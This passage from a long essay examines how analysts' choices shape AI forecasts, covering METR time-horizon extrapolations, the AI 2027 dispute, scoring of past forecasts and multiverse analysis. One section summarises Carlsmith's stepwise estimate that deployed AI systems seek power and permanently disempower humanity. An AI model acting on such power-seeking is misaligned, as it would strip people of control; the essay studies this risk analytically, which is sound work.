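METR considers the choice of tasks the largest source of uncertainty. To try to account for this, it redraws tasks at random when computing its confidence intervals, which are far wider than ESPAI's. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon, equivalent to 15 months of progress if the horizon doubles every 4 months. A few tasks can change the estimate substantially. *How to game the METR plot* reports that only 14 tasks were one to four hours long, the range in which the leading models progressed in 2025. When METR excluded the tasks it had made public, Opus 4.6's horizon dropped by 40%, almost entirely because the model had done so well on a handful of machine-learning research tasks.

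Resampling tasks from the same set can't show how the estimate would change with a different kind of task. *WeirdML Time Horizons* estimates Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 38 hours on another set of machine-learning problems, three times METR's figure, with a doubling time of 4.8 months. METR found horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight. At a 4-month doubling time, that gap would add 21 to 27 months to the time needed to reach a given horizon.

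Work inside AI companies may differ from the benchmark by nearly as much. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons extrapolated from METR's data with those OpenAI and Google reported for their own work. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 and 41 times as long as the reported ones. A fixed gap of that size would delay the date by about 20 months. Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the extrapolations implied. The delay would be longer if the gap kept widening.

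#### Choosing the years

The doubling time depends on which models the analyst includes. METR published estimates for three starting years, using both its old and new task sets. The table lists these estimates and adds the wait each implies for a 167-hour task.

| Models included | Old tasks: doubling time and wait | New tasks: doubling time and wait |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days, 37 months | 196 days, 37 months |
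| Since 2023 | 165 days, 31 months | 131 days, 25 months |
| Since 2024 | 109 days, 21 months | 89 days, 17 months |

The agreement in the first row is weaker evidence than it looks, because METR reused the oldest models' old scores instead of running those models on the new tasks. The date moves from June 2029 in the top row to October 2027 in the bottom row. The whole period provides more data, but the recent models are more relevant if the pace really has changed.

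Either estimate could be wrong about the coming years. *METR Time Horizons* expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, once companies were spending a sizeable share of their computing power on reinforcement learning. However, METR estimates that progress at Anthropic is now roughly twice as fast as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval of 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). If growth in the time horizon sped up by the same factor, a wait of 23 months would shrink to about 12, with a range of 8 to 18. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, adds that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year.

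### The shape of the trend

All these calculations assume exponential growth. Moss (2026), in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, found that four different curves fit METR's past results about equally well. For a one-month task at 50% success, the exponential curve gave a central date of September 2028. Two curves that speed up gave November 2027 and January 2028, and a curve that levels off almost never reached that level. For a 125-year task, the exponential curve gave July 2032, and the earliest central date from any curve was December 2029.

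METR defends the exponential by arguing that it fitted the data from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, and that growth has shown no sign of levelling off. That is a good reason to reject a past slowdown, but it doesn't rule out one in the next 5.75 doublings.

Moss also argued that METR's 80% horizons were about ten times too long. Tasks of the same length vary in difficulty, so a model that succeeds 80% of the time on a task of average difficulty will do worse on one picked at random. Requiring 80% success on random tasks moved the date when Moss's exponential trend reaches one-month tasks from February 2029 to October 2030. METR researchers replied that their curve already reflects the mix of easy and hard tasks, because they fit it to all the results together. Moss then withdrew the claim that METR had measured success on average tasks, but kept the lower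 estimates. A statistician working with METR had built a similar model and found 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The two models correct METR's figures in opposite directions, partly because they treat the estimated task lengths differently.

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, question whether every doubling is equally hard. They estimated how hard each task is for AI systems and found that difficulty barely rises as the time a task takes humans goes from 2 to 30 minutes, then climbs again. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. They don't dispute that past growth was exponential. But METR has no tasks longer than 30 hours, and difficulty could level off or climb sharply beyond that point. Of the 5.75 doublings needed to reach 167 hours, 2.5 are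 in this unmeasured range.

METR's chart ended with Mythos in May 2026. Its November update is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

### The dispute over AI 2027

The choice of curve was at the centre of the argument about *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and their co-authors published in April 2025. A model published with it forecast the arrival of a superhuman coder, an AI system that can do the work of the best programmers faster and more cheaply. In one version of the model, each doubling of the time horizon takes 10% less time than the one before. The wait for n doublings is then

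T = d × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) / 0.1,

which can never exceed 10d. If the first doubling takes 4 months, the horizon becomes infinite within 40 months, wherever it starts. From METR's May 2026 figure, a target of 125 working years is 33 months away on this curve, compared with 65 months on an exponential. If the present horizon were one second instead of 3 hours, the wait would be only five or six months longer. The data on current systems hardly affect the date, which depends almost entirely on the first doubling time and the 10%.

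In a long critique in June 2025, titotal argued that this curve was arbitrary and had no empirical support. titotal also objected to the model's use of RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. The team had fitted a curve to past scores to estimate when AI systems would reach the top of the benchmark, but the forecast used the team's judgement of that date.

Lifland, replying for himself and Kokotajlo, agreed that the choice of curve was fairly arbitrary, though he found titotal's alternative less plausible. He dropped one of the arguments for accelerating growth, admitted that a graph the team had publicised did not represent the model's typical output, and paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. He defended using judgement, arguing that no data exist for many of the inputs. He still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility, and said the chance by the end of that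 year was above 10% even with no built-in acceleration.

The inputs mattered as much as the equations. The original model gave medians of 2027 or 2028 with the team's inputs and 2032 with those of the forecasting company FutureSearch. A revised version, already online when titotal wrote, gave 2029 and 2030. At the end of 2025 the team replaced the model with one that put full automation of coding about three years later than the original had. According to METR's note on limitations, a single parameter of the new model, which governs how sharply growth accelerates, can move that date anywhere between 2028 and 2050. By November 2026 the team's forecasts for a superhuman AI researcher had returned to 2027.

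The original curve rose too fast at first. A commenter on tdo's *tdko's Shortform* (2025) read it as predicting an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. METR's figure for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, was 42 minutes, and the Mythos preview was still below four hours in May 2026. These results count against that curve, but an accelerating trend that started more slowly would fit them.

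### Multiplying the steps to catastrophe

Models of catastrophe have no trend to extend, so they usually break the disaster into steps. The best-known example is Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2070. Carlsmith gave each step a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones had happened:

| Step | Probability |
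|---|---|
| Building advanced, planning AI systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned but attractive ones | 40% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in harmful ways | 65% |
| This leads to the permanent disempowerment of humanity | 40% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

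Carlsmith's probabilities multiply to 5.1%. That is close to ESPAI's 5%, but it covers only one route to disaster and comes from one person. He later raised his estimate to more than 10%.

Small changes to several probabilities can greatly change their product. Raising each of the first five by ten percentage points gives a 12% probability of catastrophe, and lowering each by ten gives 1.8%. Few people could defend 65% against 55% or 75%, yet the odds of catastrophe in the two results differ by a factor of more than seven. Reviewers of the report used the same six steps and disagreed far more. David Thorstad arrived at 0.00002%, and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute at about 77%.

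Soares and others object that the method favours low answers. People hesitate to give any step a probability near 100%, so a longer list produces a smaller product. Ten steps at 90% each give only 35%. Each step's probability should also assume that the earlier steps have happened, which is hard to imagine properly. Someone who would be shocked to see powerful systems deployed and seeking power should, if that happened, become much less confident that humanity could stop them. And an analyst could as easily list everything that has to go right for humanity to survive, which would make survival look unlikely. One advantage of listing steps over making a single guess is that Thorstad and Soares can see exactly which steps they disagree about.

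#### Froolow's reanalysis

Carlsmith's calculation uses one number for each step. In *"Dissolving" AI Risk* (2022), Froolow instead used a range of estimates from a small survey of people interested in AI risk. A computer repeatedly drew a value for each step and multiplied the values together, producing a spread of possible risks. Froolow's headline figure, the geometric mean of odds, was 1.6%.

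A made-up two-step example shows where such a reduction comes from. In it, each step is equally likely to have a probability of 10% or 90%, independently of the other. The product is then 1% a quarter of the time, 9% half of the time and 81% a quarter of the time. The median is 9%, the geometric mean of odds is 12.5% and the ordinary mean is 25%. Multiplying the average for each step, 50% × 50%, also gives 25%. When the steps are independent, simulating the uncertainty always gives the same mean as multiplying the averages, so a lower headline figure has to come from using an average other than the mean.

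That choice is hard to justify for someone comparing expected losses. Froolow put the chance that the risk exceeds 35% at about 8%. Those cases alone add at least 0.08 × 35%, or 2.8%, to the mean, which is more than the headline figure. Froolow's broader point still holds. If the uncertainty is as wide as the survey suggests, the risk is probably below 3% but might be very high, and it would be valuable to find out which.

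Treating the steps as independent is also a large assumption. Whoever is right about how hard alignment is will probably be right about several steps at once. If the two steps in the invented example are always both high or both low, their product is either 81% or 1%, and the mean rises from 25% to 41%.

### Choices in plain view

Most changes to METR's calculation move the forecast date for month-long software tasks by months or a few years. In ESPAI, changing the question format moved the forecast date by 17 years, and changing the definition of the milestone moved it by 69. METR's forecast looks steadier partly because its target is so close. For tasks that take 125 working years, two reasonable doubling times give dates four years apart, and changing one parameter of the AI Futures Project's model moves its forecast by 22 years. The time horizon also doesn't show whether a system that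 completes month-long software tasks could run a research programme or do most jobs. Forecasters have to judge that themselves, as survey respondents do.

Getting a date from METR's trend requires seven choices, as many as the survey estimate of "2047" did: a success rate, a set of tasks, a way of timing people, a success curve, a starting year, a shape for future growth and a target. Outsiders can rerun the forecast with different choices, but they can't break down a survey respondent's answer of "20 years" in the same way. ErnestScribbler could measure how failed human attempts affect the horizons, and titotal could find where a judgement had replaced a fitted curve. Sarma and colleagues recommend making such checks routine for influential models, through bodies independent of the companies whose progress the models predict. The checks so far have been most informative about inputs with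 plenty of data behind them. For growth beyond 30-hour tasks, or the connections between Carlsmith's steps, an outsider can replace one assumption with another but has almost nothing to test either against.

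## Can forecasts that have already come due show which choices were better?

By late 2026 many short-range AI forecasts had come due, and the XPT has one of the longest records. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, 38 of the 172 questions XPT participants answered in 2022 now have known outcomes. The table gives the probabilities each group assigned to four AI results that later occurred.

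| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Experts' probability divided by superforecasters' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% | 2.2 |
| Gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | 3.7 |

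AI systems performed at gold-medal level in July 2025. Both groups had expected slower progress, especially the superforecasters. All four questions depended on how fast language models would improve, so a single surprise could explain every row. In that case, the evidence for the experts' view of AI is closer to a factor of two to four than to 65, the product of the four ratios. A factor of 65 would be strong evidence, but multiplying the ratios is valid only if the questions are independent.

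Over all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The experts did worse on climate technology, where both groups expected too much progress. Green hydrogen cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and climate technology, which made their forecasts more accurate only on AI. Their better AI forecasts may therefore partly reflect a general optimism among specialists about their own technology.

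In other AI forecasts, the ranking was reversed. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes benchmark forecasts from the years around the XPT in which both forecasters and experts underestimated progress, experts by more.

Individual XPT participants did no better than two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other continuing the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that didn't happen. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's, but still didn't beat the trend rule. These results support combining forecasts and extrapolating over a few years, but they don't show whether a median is better than a mean.

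### The mathematics of 2026

ESPAI's largest known miss so far is in mathematics. Grace and colleagues report that in 2023, respondents gave AI a 50% chance of proving theorems publishable in top journals by 2045, and of solving a long-standing problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems, by 2050. The next edition was no closer, with a median date of about 2054 for solving such a problem, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

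Todd dates the first AI solution of a Millennium Prize problem to September 2026. The mathematician Alpöge announced a second on 20 November, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with Anthropic's model Claude. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), two organisations that support the proof-checking language Lean endorsed the proof the next day.

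So the wait was about three years instead of 27. It was even shorter by the survey's definition, which counts a task as feasible once a leading lab could achieve it within a year if it chose to. But a 50% chance by 2050 leaves room for earlier arrival. If the chance of success had been the same every year, a 50% chance within 27 years would imply about a 7% chance within three (1 − 2^(−3/27)). The respondents' combined curve may have had a different shape, but they clearly thought a solution by 2026 was possible but unlikely.

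Few others came closer. Todd, a writer on AI who also sits on the LEAP panel, had given a 7% chance by the end of 2027. He names Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, as one of the few who predicted the result. Schmidt made that forecast in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Sarma and colleagues report that LEAP's experts disagreed widely about the chance by 2040, with a quarter putting it at 81% and another quarter at 30%.

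### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

People who already expected rapid progress forecast benchmark results well over a single year. The website AI Digest recruited 421 people, mostly through its newsletter and posts on X, to forecast AI progress in 2025. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030. The research group Epoch AI compared their median forecasts with the results.

| Measure | Value when people answered | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Result |
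|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

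(The starting values for the first, second and fifth rows include OpenAI's o3 model, announced while the survey was open.)

The median FrontierMath forecast was nearly perfect because it combined answers from two groups that erred in opposite directions. People who answered before the o3 announcement were about 30% too low, and those who answered afterwards were about 10% too high.

Participants could also give a range that they thought was 80% likely to contain the answer. About 81% of the ranges for the five benchmarks contained it, so as a group, the people who gave them judged their uncertainty well on those questions. Only 58% of the revenue ranges contained the answer. The survey had supplied an outdated starting figure for revenue, but Epoch AI estimates that even with the correct figure, people who expected revenue to triple would have forecast only $19.2 billion.

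Respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 did no better at forecasting benchmark results than those who expected it later. Their average forecasting score was slightly lower, though the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.39). So a good forecast of next year's benchmarks is no sign that someone's HLMI date is right, because two people can expect the same benchmark results and disagree about how much those results matter.

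LEAP's panelists expected slower progress. In late 2025 the median expert forecast a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that this meant solving five of 15 problems, so each problem changes the score by about seven points. Even so, an error of five years is too large for one or two problems to explain.

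In April and May 2026, the panel forecast what METR's 80% time horizon would be at the end of the year. It stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. The Mythos preview reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed. The experts' median implied that the horizon would double about every seven months. Doubling every four months would have taken it to 6.4 hours by December, close to Todd's forecast of six.

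Todd reviewed 18 months of such forecasts and concluded that superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it had already reached $100 billion by July. Most forecasters, including Todd, were more accurate about employment and GDP. They expected AI to have no large effects on either by now, and Todd finds none.

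### Why early scoring favours early dates

These records suggest that choices leading to earlier dates have produced more accurate forecasts of AI capabilities. Part of that advantage comes from scoring the forecasts so soon.

Suppose 100 unrelated milestones each have a 50% chance of arriving within ten years, with the same chance each year until they arrive, and a forecaster gives exactly these probabilities. After three years, about 19 will have arrived, all at least seven years before their 50% date. Anyone who scores only those 19 will conclude that the forecasts were much too late, even though the probabilities were exactly right. Errors in the other direction can't show up yet, because no milestone is late until the tenth year has passed. Statisticians call such data censored because the observation period ends before some of the events have happened.

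The fair test is to choose a date first and include every milestone, whether or not it has arrived. In the example, the forecaster gave each milestone a 19% chance of arriving by the third year, and 19 of the 100 did.

The XPT's four AI results and the AI Digest survey largely pass this test, because participants forecast what would happen by a set date. ESPAI's mathematics forecasts don't. Of the 39 tasks for which respondents gave dates, the two about mathematics had the longest waits, so those dates had the most room to turn out too late. Respondents also expected AI to need 17 years before it could install the electrical wiring in a new home, and nobody can show that this was too optimistic until 2040. LEAP's forecasts for 2030 have the same problem. Because a record score can't go down, a forecast that is too low can be proved wrong at any time, but one that is too high can't be proved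 wrong before the deadline.

Todd's verdict also leans this way, because it counts some forecasts for the end of 2026 that events had already overtaken by October, while Todd's own revenue forecast of $225 billion, which may prove too high, was still open. This exaggerates how one-sided the errors were, but correcting for it probably wouldn't reverse the verdict, because the misses in mathematics and programming are so large.

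#### What this means for question format and averaging

Of the choices that move a forecast date, only the choice of respondents has been scored directly, in the XPT. The case for ESPAI's fixed-probabilities format is an inference. The format gives earlier dates, and AI has advanced faster than most people expected, so its answers were probably less wrong. The same reasoning favors the mean over the median, because the mean gives higher probabilities in the early years. It would also favor any rule that halved every predicted wait, even one with no justification.

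Whether HLMI arrives by 2033 will provide little evidence about which question format is better. The median answers in the fixed-probabilities format imply roughly a 24% chance that it will, while the median answer in the fixed-years format was 10%. If HLMI hasn't arrived by then, the result will favour the fixed-years format by a ratio of only 1.2, because the two formats implied 90% and 76% chances of that outcome. If it has arrived, the result will favour the fixed-probabilities format by a ratio of 2.4.

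The 39 tasks offer a better comparison. Each received about 250 forecasts, roughly 125 in each format. For each task, an analyst could calculate the probability each format gave that AI would be able to do it by the end of 2026, then score both formats against what AI systems can do. Progress on one task often brings progress on others, so the 39 tasks would supply less evidence than 39 unrelated events, but far more than one date for HLMI.

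### The choices made in scoring

Scoring forecasts also requires judgment calls, starting with which forecasts to include. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks the most prominent public predictions. By September it had settled five, and only one had come true. The failures included forecasts that radiologists would be obsolete and that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025. A reader of the ledger would conclude that AI is overhyped, the opposite of Todd's conclusion. The one forecast that came true was that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad, which the XPT's superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance.

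Scorers must also decide what counts as the event. Alpöge guided the search that led to the Riemann proof, and Claude supplied a crucial suggestion late in the argument. A scorer who requires the AI to work alone could reject the proof. A scorer who waits for the Clay Mathematics Institute to pay the prize would settle the question later than one who accepts the Lean check.

Benchmarks leave similar room for judgement. Epoch AI first recorded the OSWorld result as 66.3%, then raised it to 72.6%, which increased the AI Digest forecasters' error from about six points to 13. For FrontierMath, the starting score of about 24% came from OpenAI's test of o3, while the final score came from Epoch AI, whose own test of o3 gave 18.7%. The survey also asked whether OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger that its models could manipulate people's beliefs. OpenAI dropped that category during the year,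 so nobody could score the answers.

The comparison also depends on how error is measured. On the Olympiad question, squared error gives the two XPT groups similar penalties. The superforecasters' is (1 − 0.023)², or 0.95, and the experts' is 0.84, which is 12% lower. The logarithmic penalty, −log p, is 35% lower for the experts, because the gap between the groups' penalties depends on the ratio of their probabilities. Partial credit can also change a score. The State of AI Report, an annual review by investors, graded 69 of its own forecasts and scored 48%, or 57% with half a point for those that were partly right.

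The score for the scenario *AI 2027* depends on how its results are averaged. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) divided the actual pace of progress by the pace they had predicted. Combining the results by category gave 58–66%, depending on the method, while treating each prediction separately gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. They consider the lower range more informative and chose about 65% as their headline, though they raised their estimate to about 75% after seeing later data. METR's time horizon was growing at 1.04 times the pace in a typical run of their original model, but at only 0.66 times the pace on the graph they had mistakenly published. All of these figures except the 1.04 indicate that the scenario predicted faster progress than occurred, though their revenue forecast was slightly too low.

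### Why a good record on capabilities says little about extinction

Among XPT participants, accuracy on the 38 settled questions had almost no correlation with estimates of long-term risk. The most accurate quarter did not give reliably higher or lower risk estimates than the rest. This test is weak and could miss a real link, because only some of the questions concerned AI and luck could explain much of the difference between participants' scores.

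There is also little reason to expect a strong link. Someone can predict benchmark scores perfectly and still be wrong about whether powerful systems will seek power or whether people could stop them. The XPT's superforecasters had underestimated AI progress, but correcting that mistake wouldn't raise their extinction estimate to the experts' level, since it stayed lower even when they assumed that AGI or something similar would arrive by 2070. Most of the remaining disagreement must concern what happens after such systems exist, which no benchmark measures.

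Three-quarters of the AI Digest respondents gave HLMI more than a 10% chance of leading to extremely bad outcomes. As a group, the respondents forecast benchmarks well but were less reliable on AI's effects in the world, expecting about half the revenue and three times the public concern that followed. They also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear risks to "high" in 2025, which it did.

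The extinction forecasts can't show which choices were better either. If AI causes extinction by 2030, nobody will be left to score them. If it doesn't, the median superforecaster will have given that outcome a 99.9999% chance and the median expert 99.98%, so their scores will be almost identical.

The XPT's next questions come due in 2030, and one will separate the groups a little better. Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by then that AGI exists, while experts gave 9%. That question still concerns capability, and its answer depends on one person's judgement. LEAP's question about an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion in damage comes closer to measuring danger. The experts' answers imply roughly a 31% chance of such an event by 2035. People will be able to check that forecast, but a disaster on that scale would be only weak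 evidence about the chance of one that kills everybody.

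## What does a multiverse analysis of these figures show?

Nobody can yet score forecasts of HLMI or extinction, so analysts can't use track records to choose a question format or averaging rule. They can instead run a multiverse analysis, which tries every defensible combination of choices and reports all the results.

### How the method works

Steegen, Tuerlinckx and colleagues (2016) introduced the method in *Increasing Transparency Through a Multiverse Analysis*, using a 2013 psychology study as their example. That study reported that single women were less religious on the fertile days of their menstrual cycle, while women in relationships were more religious on those days.

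The first step was to list the choices the original authors had made while preparing their data, along with reasonable alternatives, many of them taken from the same authors' other papers. For example, an analyst could count a woman who was dating one partner as single, count her as being in a relationship, or leave her out. There were also five definitions of the fertile days, two ways to predict a woman's next period, three rules about irregular cycles and two rules about women who were unsure of their dates. For the first of the study's two surveys, the options multiply to

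5 × 2 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 180.

Sixty of these combinations were inconsistent, for example because they used a woman's reported cycle length to decide whether to exclude her but a calculated length to predict her next period. Steegen and colleagues dropped those and ran the original test on each of the other 120 versions of the data. The published result had a p-value of 0.012, but only 7 of the 120 versions gave a p-value below 0.05. In the second survey, 88 of 210 versions did.

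Finally, to find out which choices drove the results, Steegen and colleagues arranged all 210 p-values from the second survey in a grid. The effect mostly disappeared when women who were dating one partner counted as being in a relationship, while the rules for excluding women made little difference. A clearer question about relationships would have removed the first choice and cut the number of combinations from 120 to 40 in the first survey and from 210 to 70 in the second. They call this "deflating" the multiverse.

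Simonsohn, Simmons and Nelson, who ran the Beatles experiment, developed a similar method in *Specification Curve* (2015). They include a specification only if it fits the theory under test, is statistically valid and is not redundant, meaning almost identical to another in the set. Their main example was a paper claiming that hurricanes with feminine names kill more people. They found 1,728 reasonable specifications, with estimates from 1 fewer death to 12 more. Most estimates were positive, as the paper had predicted, but only 37 were statistically significant.

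A specification curve plots such estimates from lowest to highest, with marks under each to show the choices behind it. Critics of the hurricane paper had argued for four different ways to analyse the data, each in a separate published letter. Simonsohn and colleagues point out that the journal could have printed nearly 1,700 letters, each with a specification that makes the effect go away, and 37 replies, each with a specification that keeps it.

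They also test the curve as a whole. They shuffle the names among the hurricanes, so that any link between names and deaths is accidental, and rerun all 1,728 specifications. Repeating this many times shows how often chance produces a curve like the real one. This test doesn't work for a date such as 2047, because a date isn't an effect that could be zero. It would work for the effect of question format, because the ESPAI team assigned the formats at random. An analyst could shuffle the format labels on the respondents' fitted curves and count how often a 17-year gap appears by chance.

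Each of the three conditions would rule out some way of analyzing the ESPAI data. Leaving out everyone who answered "never" fails the first, because the result would describe only the researchers who expect HLMI to arrive. Taking the mean of the years fails the second, because a single "never" can determine the result. Replacing the 100,000,000 years that stand for "never" with 90,000,000 fails the third.

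### Which results belong together

In the later paper *What's a multiverse good for anyway?*, Rohrer, Hullman and Andrew Gelman, who co-wrote the 2016 paper, argue that the method is useful for criticising a published analysis but can fail as a way to answer a research question. It fails when the specifications estimate different quantities, because the spread of the results then no longer measures how uncertain any one answer is. They cite a reanalysis of the red-card study, which found that the 29 teams disagreed much less once it kept only the analyses that plausibly estimated the same quantity.

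This objection applies especially to AI forecasts. The chance of extinction by 2030 should differ from the chance by 2100, so a chart that mixed them would make a coherent forecaster look inconsistent. Each combination of event and time limit should have its own panel, within which only the question format, the exclusions, the curve and the averaging rule vary. Questions that differ in the severity or cause of the disaster, or in their assumptions, also need separate panels.

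HLMI and FAOL are a harder case, because the two definitions look equivalent but respondents dated them 69 years apart. When analysts can't tell whether two options are equivalent, the methodologists Del Giudice and Gangestad recommend separate multiverses. Rohrer and colleagues note that this makes more work for everyone, including readers. For ESPAI, the extra work is only a second panel, which seems justified because it keeps the survey's largest effect visible.

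Averaging rules aren't a perfect fit for a multiverse analysis either, because the median and the mean suit different purposes. They belong in one panel only if it addresses a loose question, such as what these researchers collectively expect. For a more precise question, only half of the panel is relevant. The choice of respondents also depends on the question. AI researchers and superforecasters both provide estimates of when HLMI will arrive, but the superforecasters' answers are irrelevant if the question is what AI researchers believe.

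### A small multiverse of dates

The median answers that Adamczewski tabulated from the 2023 survey are enough for a first example, with no curve fitting.

| Event | Fixed probabilities | Fixed years |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI | 50% after 20 years (2043) | 50% after 40 years (2063) |
| FAOL | 50% after 70 years (2093) | 10% after 50 years (2073) |

Changing the format doubles the wait for HLMI. Changing the event from HLMI to FAOL makes the wait 3.5 times as long in the fixed-probabilities column. The last cell has no 50% date because the question stopped at 50 years, so we know only that the date falls after 2073. The format still seems to matter for FAOL. In the fixed-probabilities format, the median answers rise from 10% at 40 years to 50% at 70 years. A straight line between them gives 23% at 50 years, compared with 10% in the fixed-years format.

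The survey team's averaged curves for HLMI reach 50% after 17 years in the fixed-probabilities format, 34 in the fixed-years format and 24 when the two are combined. With the two medians, the HLMI panel has five dates: 2040, 2043, 2047, 2057 and 2063.

The two choices hardly interact. The fixed-years format doubles the wait, from 17 to 34 years with the averaged curve and from 20 to 40 with the median, and using the median makes the wait 18% longer in either format. The effects probably match less closely than these whole-year figures suggest. The published date of 2047 is in the middle of the panel, and the other defensible dates run from 7 years earlier to 16 years later.

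For FAOL, the available dates are 2093 from the median and 2116 from the averaged curve, both at least 30 years later than any date in the HLMI panel. Changing the definition therefore moves the date further than changing both the format and the averaging rule.

A chart of all seven dates could mislead readers, who tend to assume that the results a multiverse produces most often are the most likely to be right. Rohrer and colleagues call this mistake the "illusion of probability", a term from an earlier survey of such charts. Five of the seven dates fall before 2070, but that 71% share isn't the probability of an early date. It only reflects the number of HLMI specifications in the set, and an analyst could raise the share by adding more.

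### Ranking the choices that move a date

The next table ranks the main choices by how much they move a date. Each shift is in the 50% date unless the table gives another probability.

| Choice | Change | Shift | Type of comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | HLMI to FAOL | 69 years | Random groups, but the questions differed in several ways |
| Point on the curve | 10% date to 50% date, HLMI | 20 years | Same curve |
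| Respondents | Metaculus forecasters (2026) to XPT superforecasters (2022), 25% date for AGI | 19 years | Not random, and mixed with the passage of time |
| Question format | Fixed probabilities to fixed years, HLMI | 17–20 years | Random groups, one difference |
| Age of the survey | 2023 edition to 2022 edition, HLMI | 13 years | Different samples from different sets of venues |
| Condition | Assuming AGI by 2100 to not assuming it, LEAP | About 7 years | Same answers, approximate |
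| Averaging rule | Averaged curve to median, HLMI | 3–6 years | Same answers |
| Curve | Gamma to flexible | Close to zero | Same answers |

Only two rows come from randomised comparisons, and only the question-format row isolates a single difference. The 19-year difference in the respondents row could be due as much to AI progress between 2022 and 2026 as to who responded. The last three rows don't need random groups because the analyst applies different calculations to the same answers.

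The order would change at other points on the curve. The averaging rule, for example, matters more for the 10% and 80% dates.

### The same exercise for catastrophe

Respondents to surveys of catastrophe give a probability directly, so the choices can be compared using odds ratios. The fourth column shows whether both versions of the question concern the same event over the same period.

| Choice | Change | Odds ratio | Same event? | Type of comparison |
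|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer scale | Public, extinction from AI by 2100: 1 in 30 million to 2% | About 610,000 | Yes | Same population, but the examples changed too |
| Severity | LEAP, by 2050: catastrophe under rapid progress (5%) to smaller event (62%) | 31 | No | Same panel, but the condition changed too |
| Time limit | LEAP, rapid progress: by 2030 (1%) to by 2100 (10%) | 11 | No | Same panel |
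| Respondents | XPT, extinction from AI by 2100: superforecasters (0.38%) to AI experts (3%) | 8 | Yes | Same question, groups not random |
| Pace of AI progress | LEAP, by 2100: slow (2%) to rapid (10%) | 5.4 | No | Same panel |
| Summary | ESPAI, AI advances: median (5%) to mean (16.2%) | 3.7 | Yes | Same answers |
| Named cause | ESPAI: AI advances (5%) to loss of control (10%) | 2.1 | No | Random groups |
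| 100-year limit | ESPAI: no limit (5%) to limit (5%) | 1.0 | No | Random groups |

Only the three rows marked "yes" could share a panel, and the row for respondents could do so only if the panel's question is about the risk itself. Of these, the answer scale has by far the largest effect, although the evidence for it comes from a single experiment on members of the public. Choosing between the median and the mean has a much smaller effect, but that effect is certain because anyone can calculate both from the same 1,321 answers.

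The rows for severity, time limit and pace compare different events or conditions, so large ratios in those rows don't indicate fragility. The row for named cause is an exception because the narrower cause got the higher probability, which must be an effect of the questionnaire.

#### Why changing one thing at a time isn't enough

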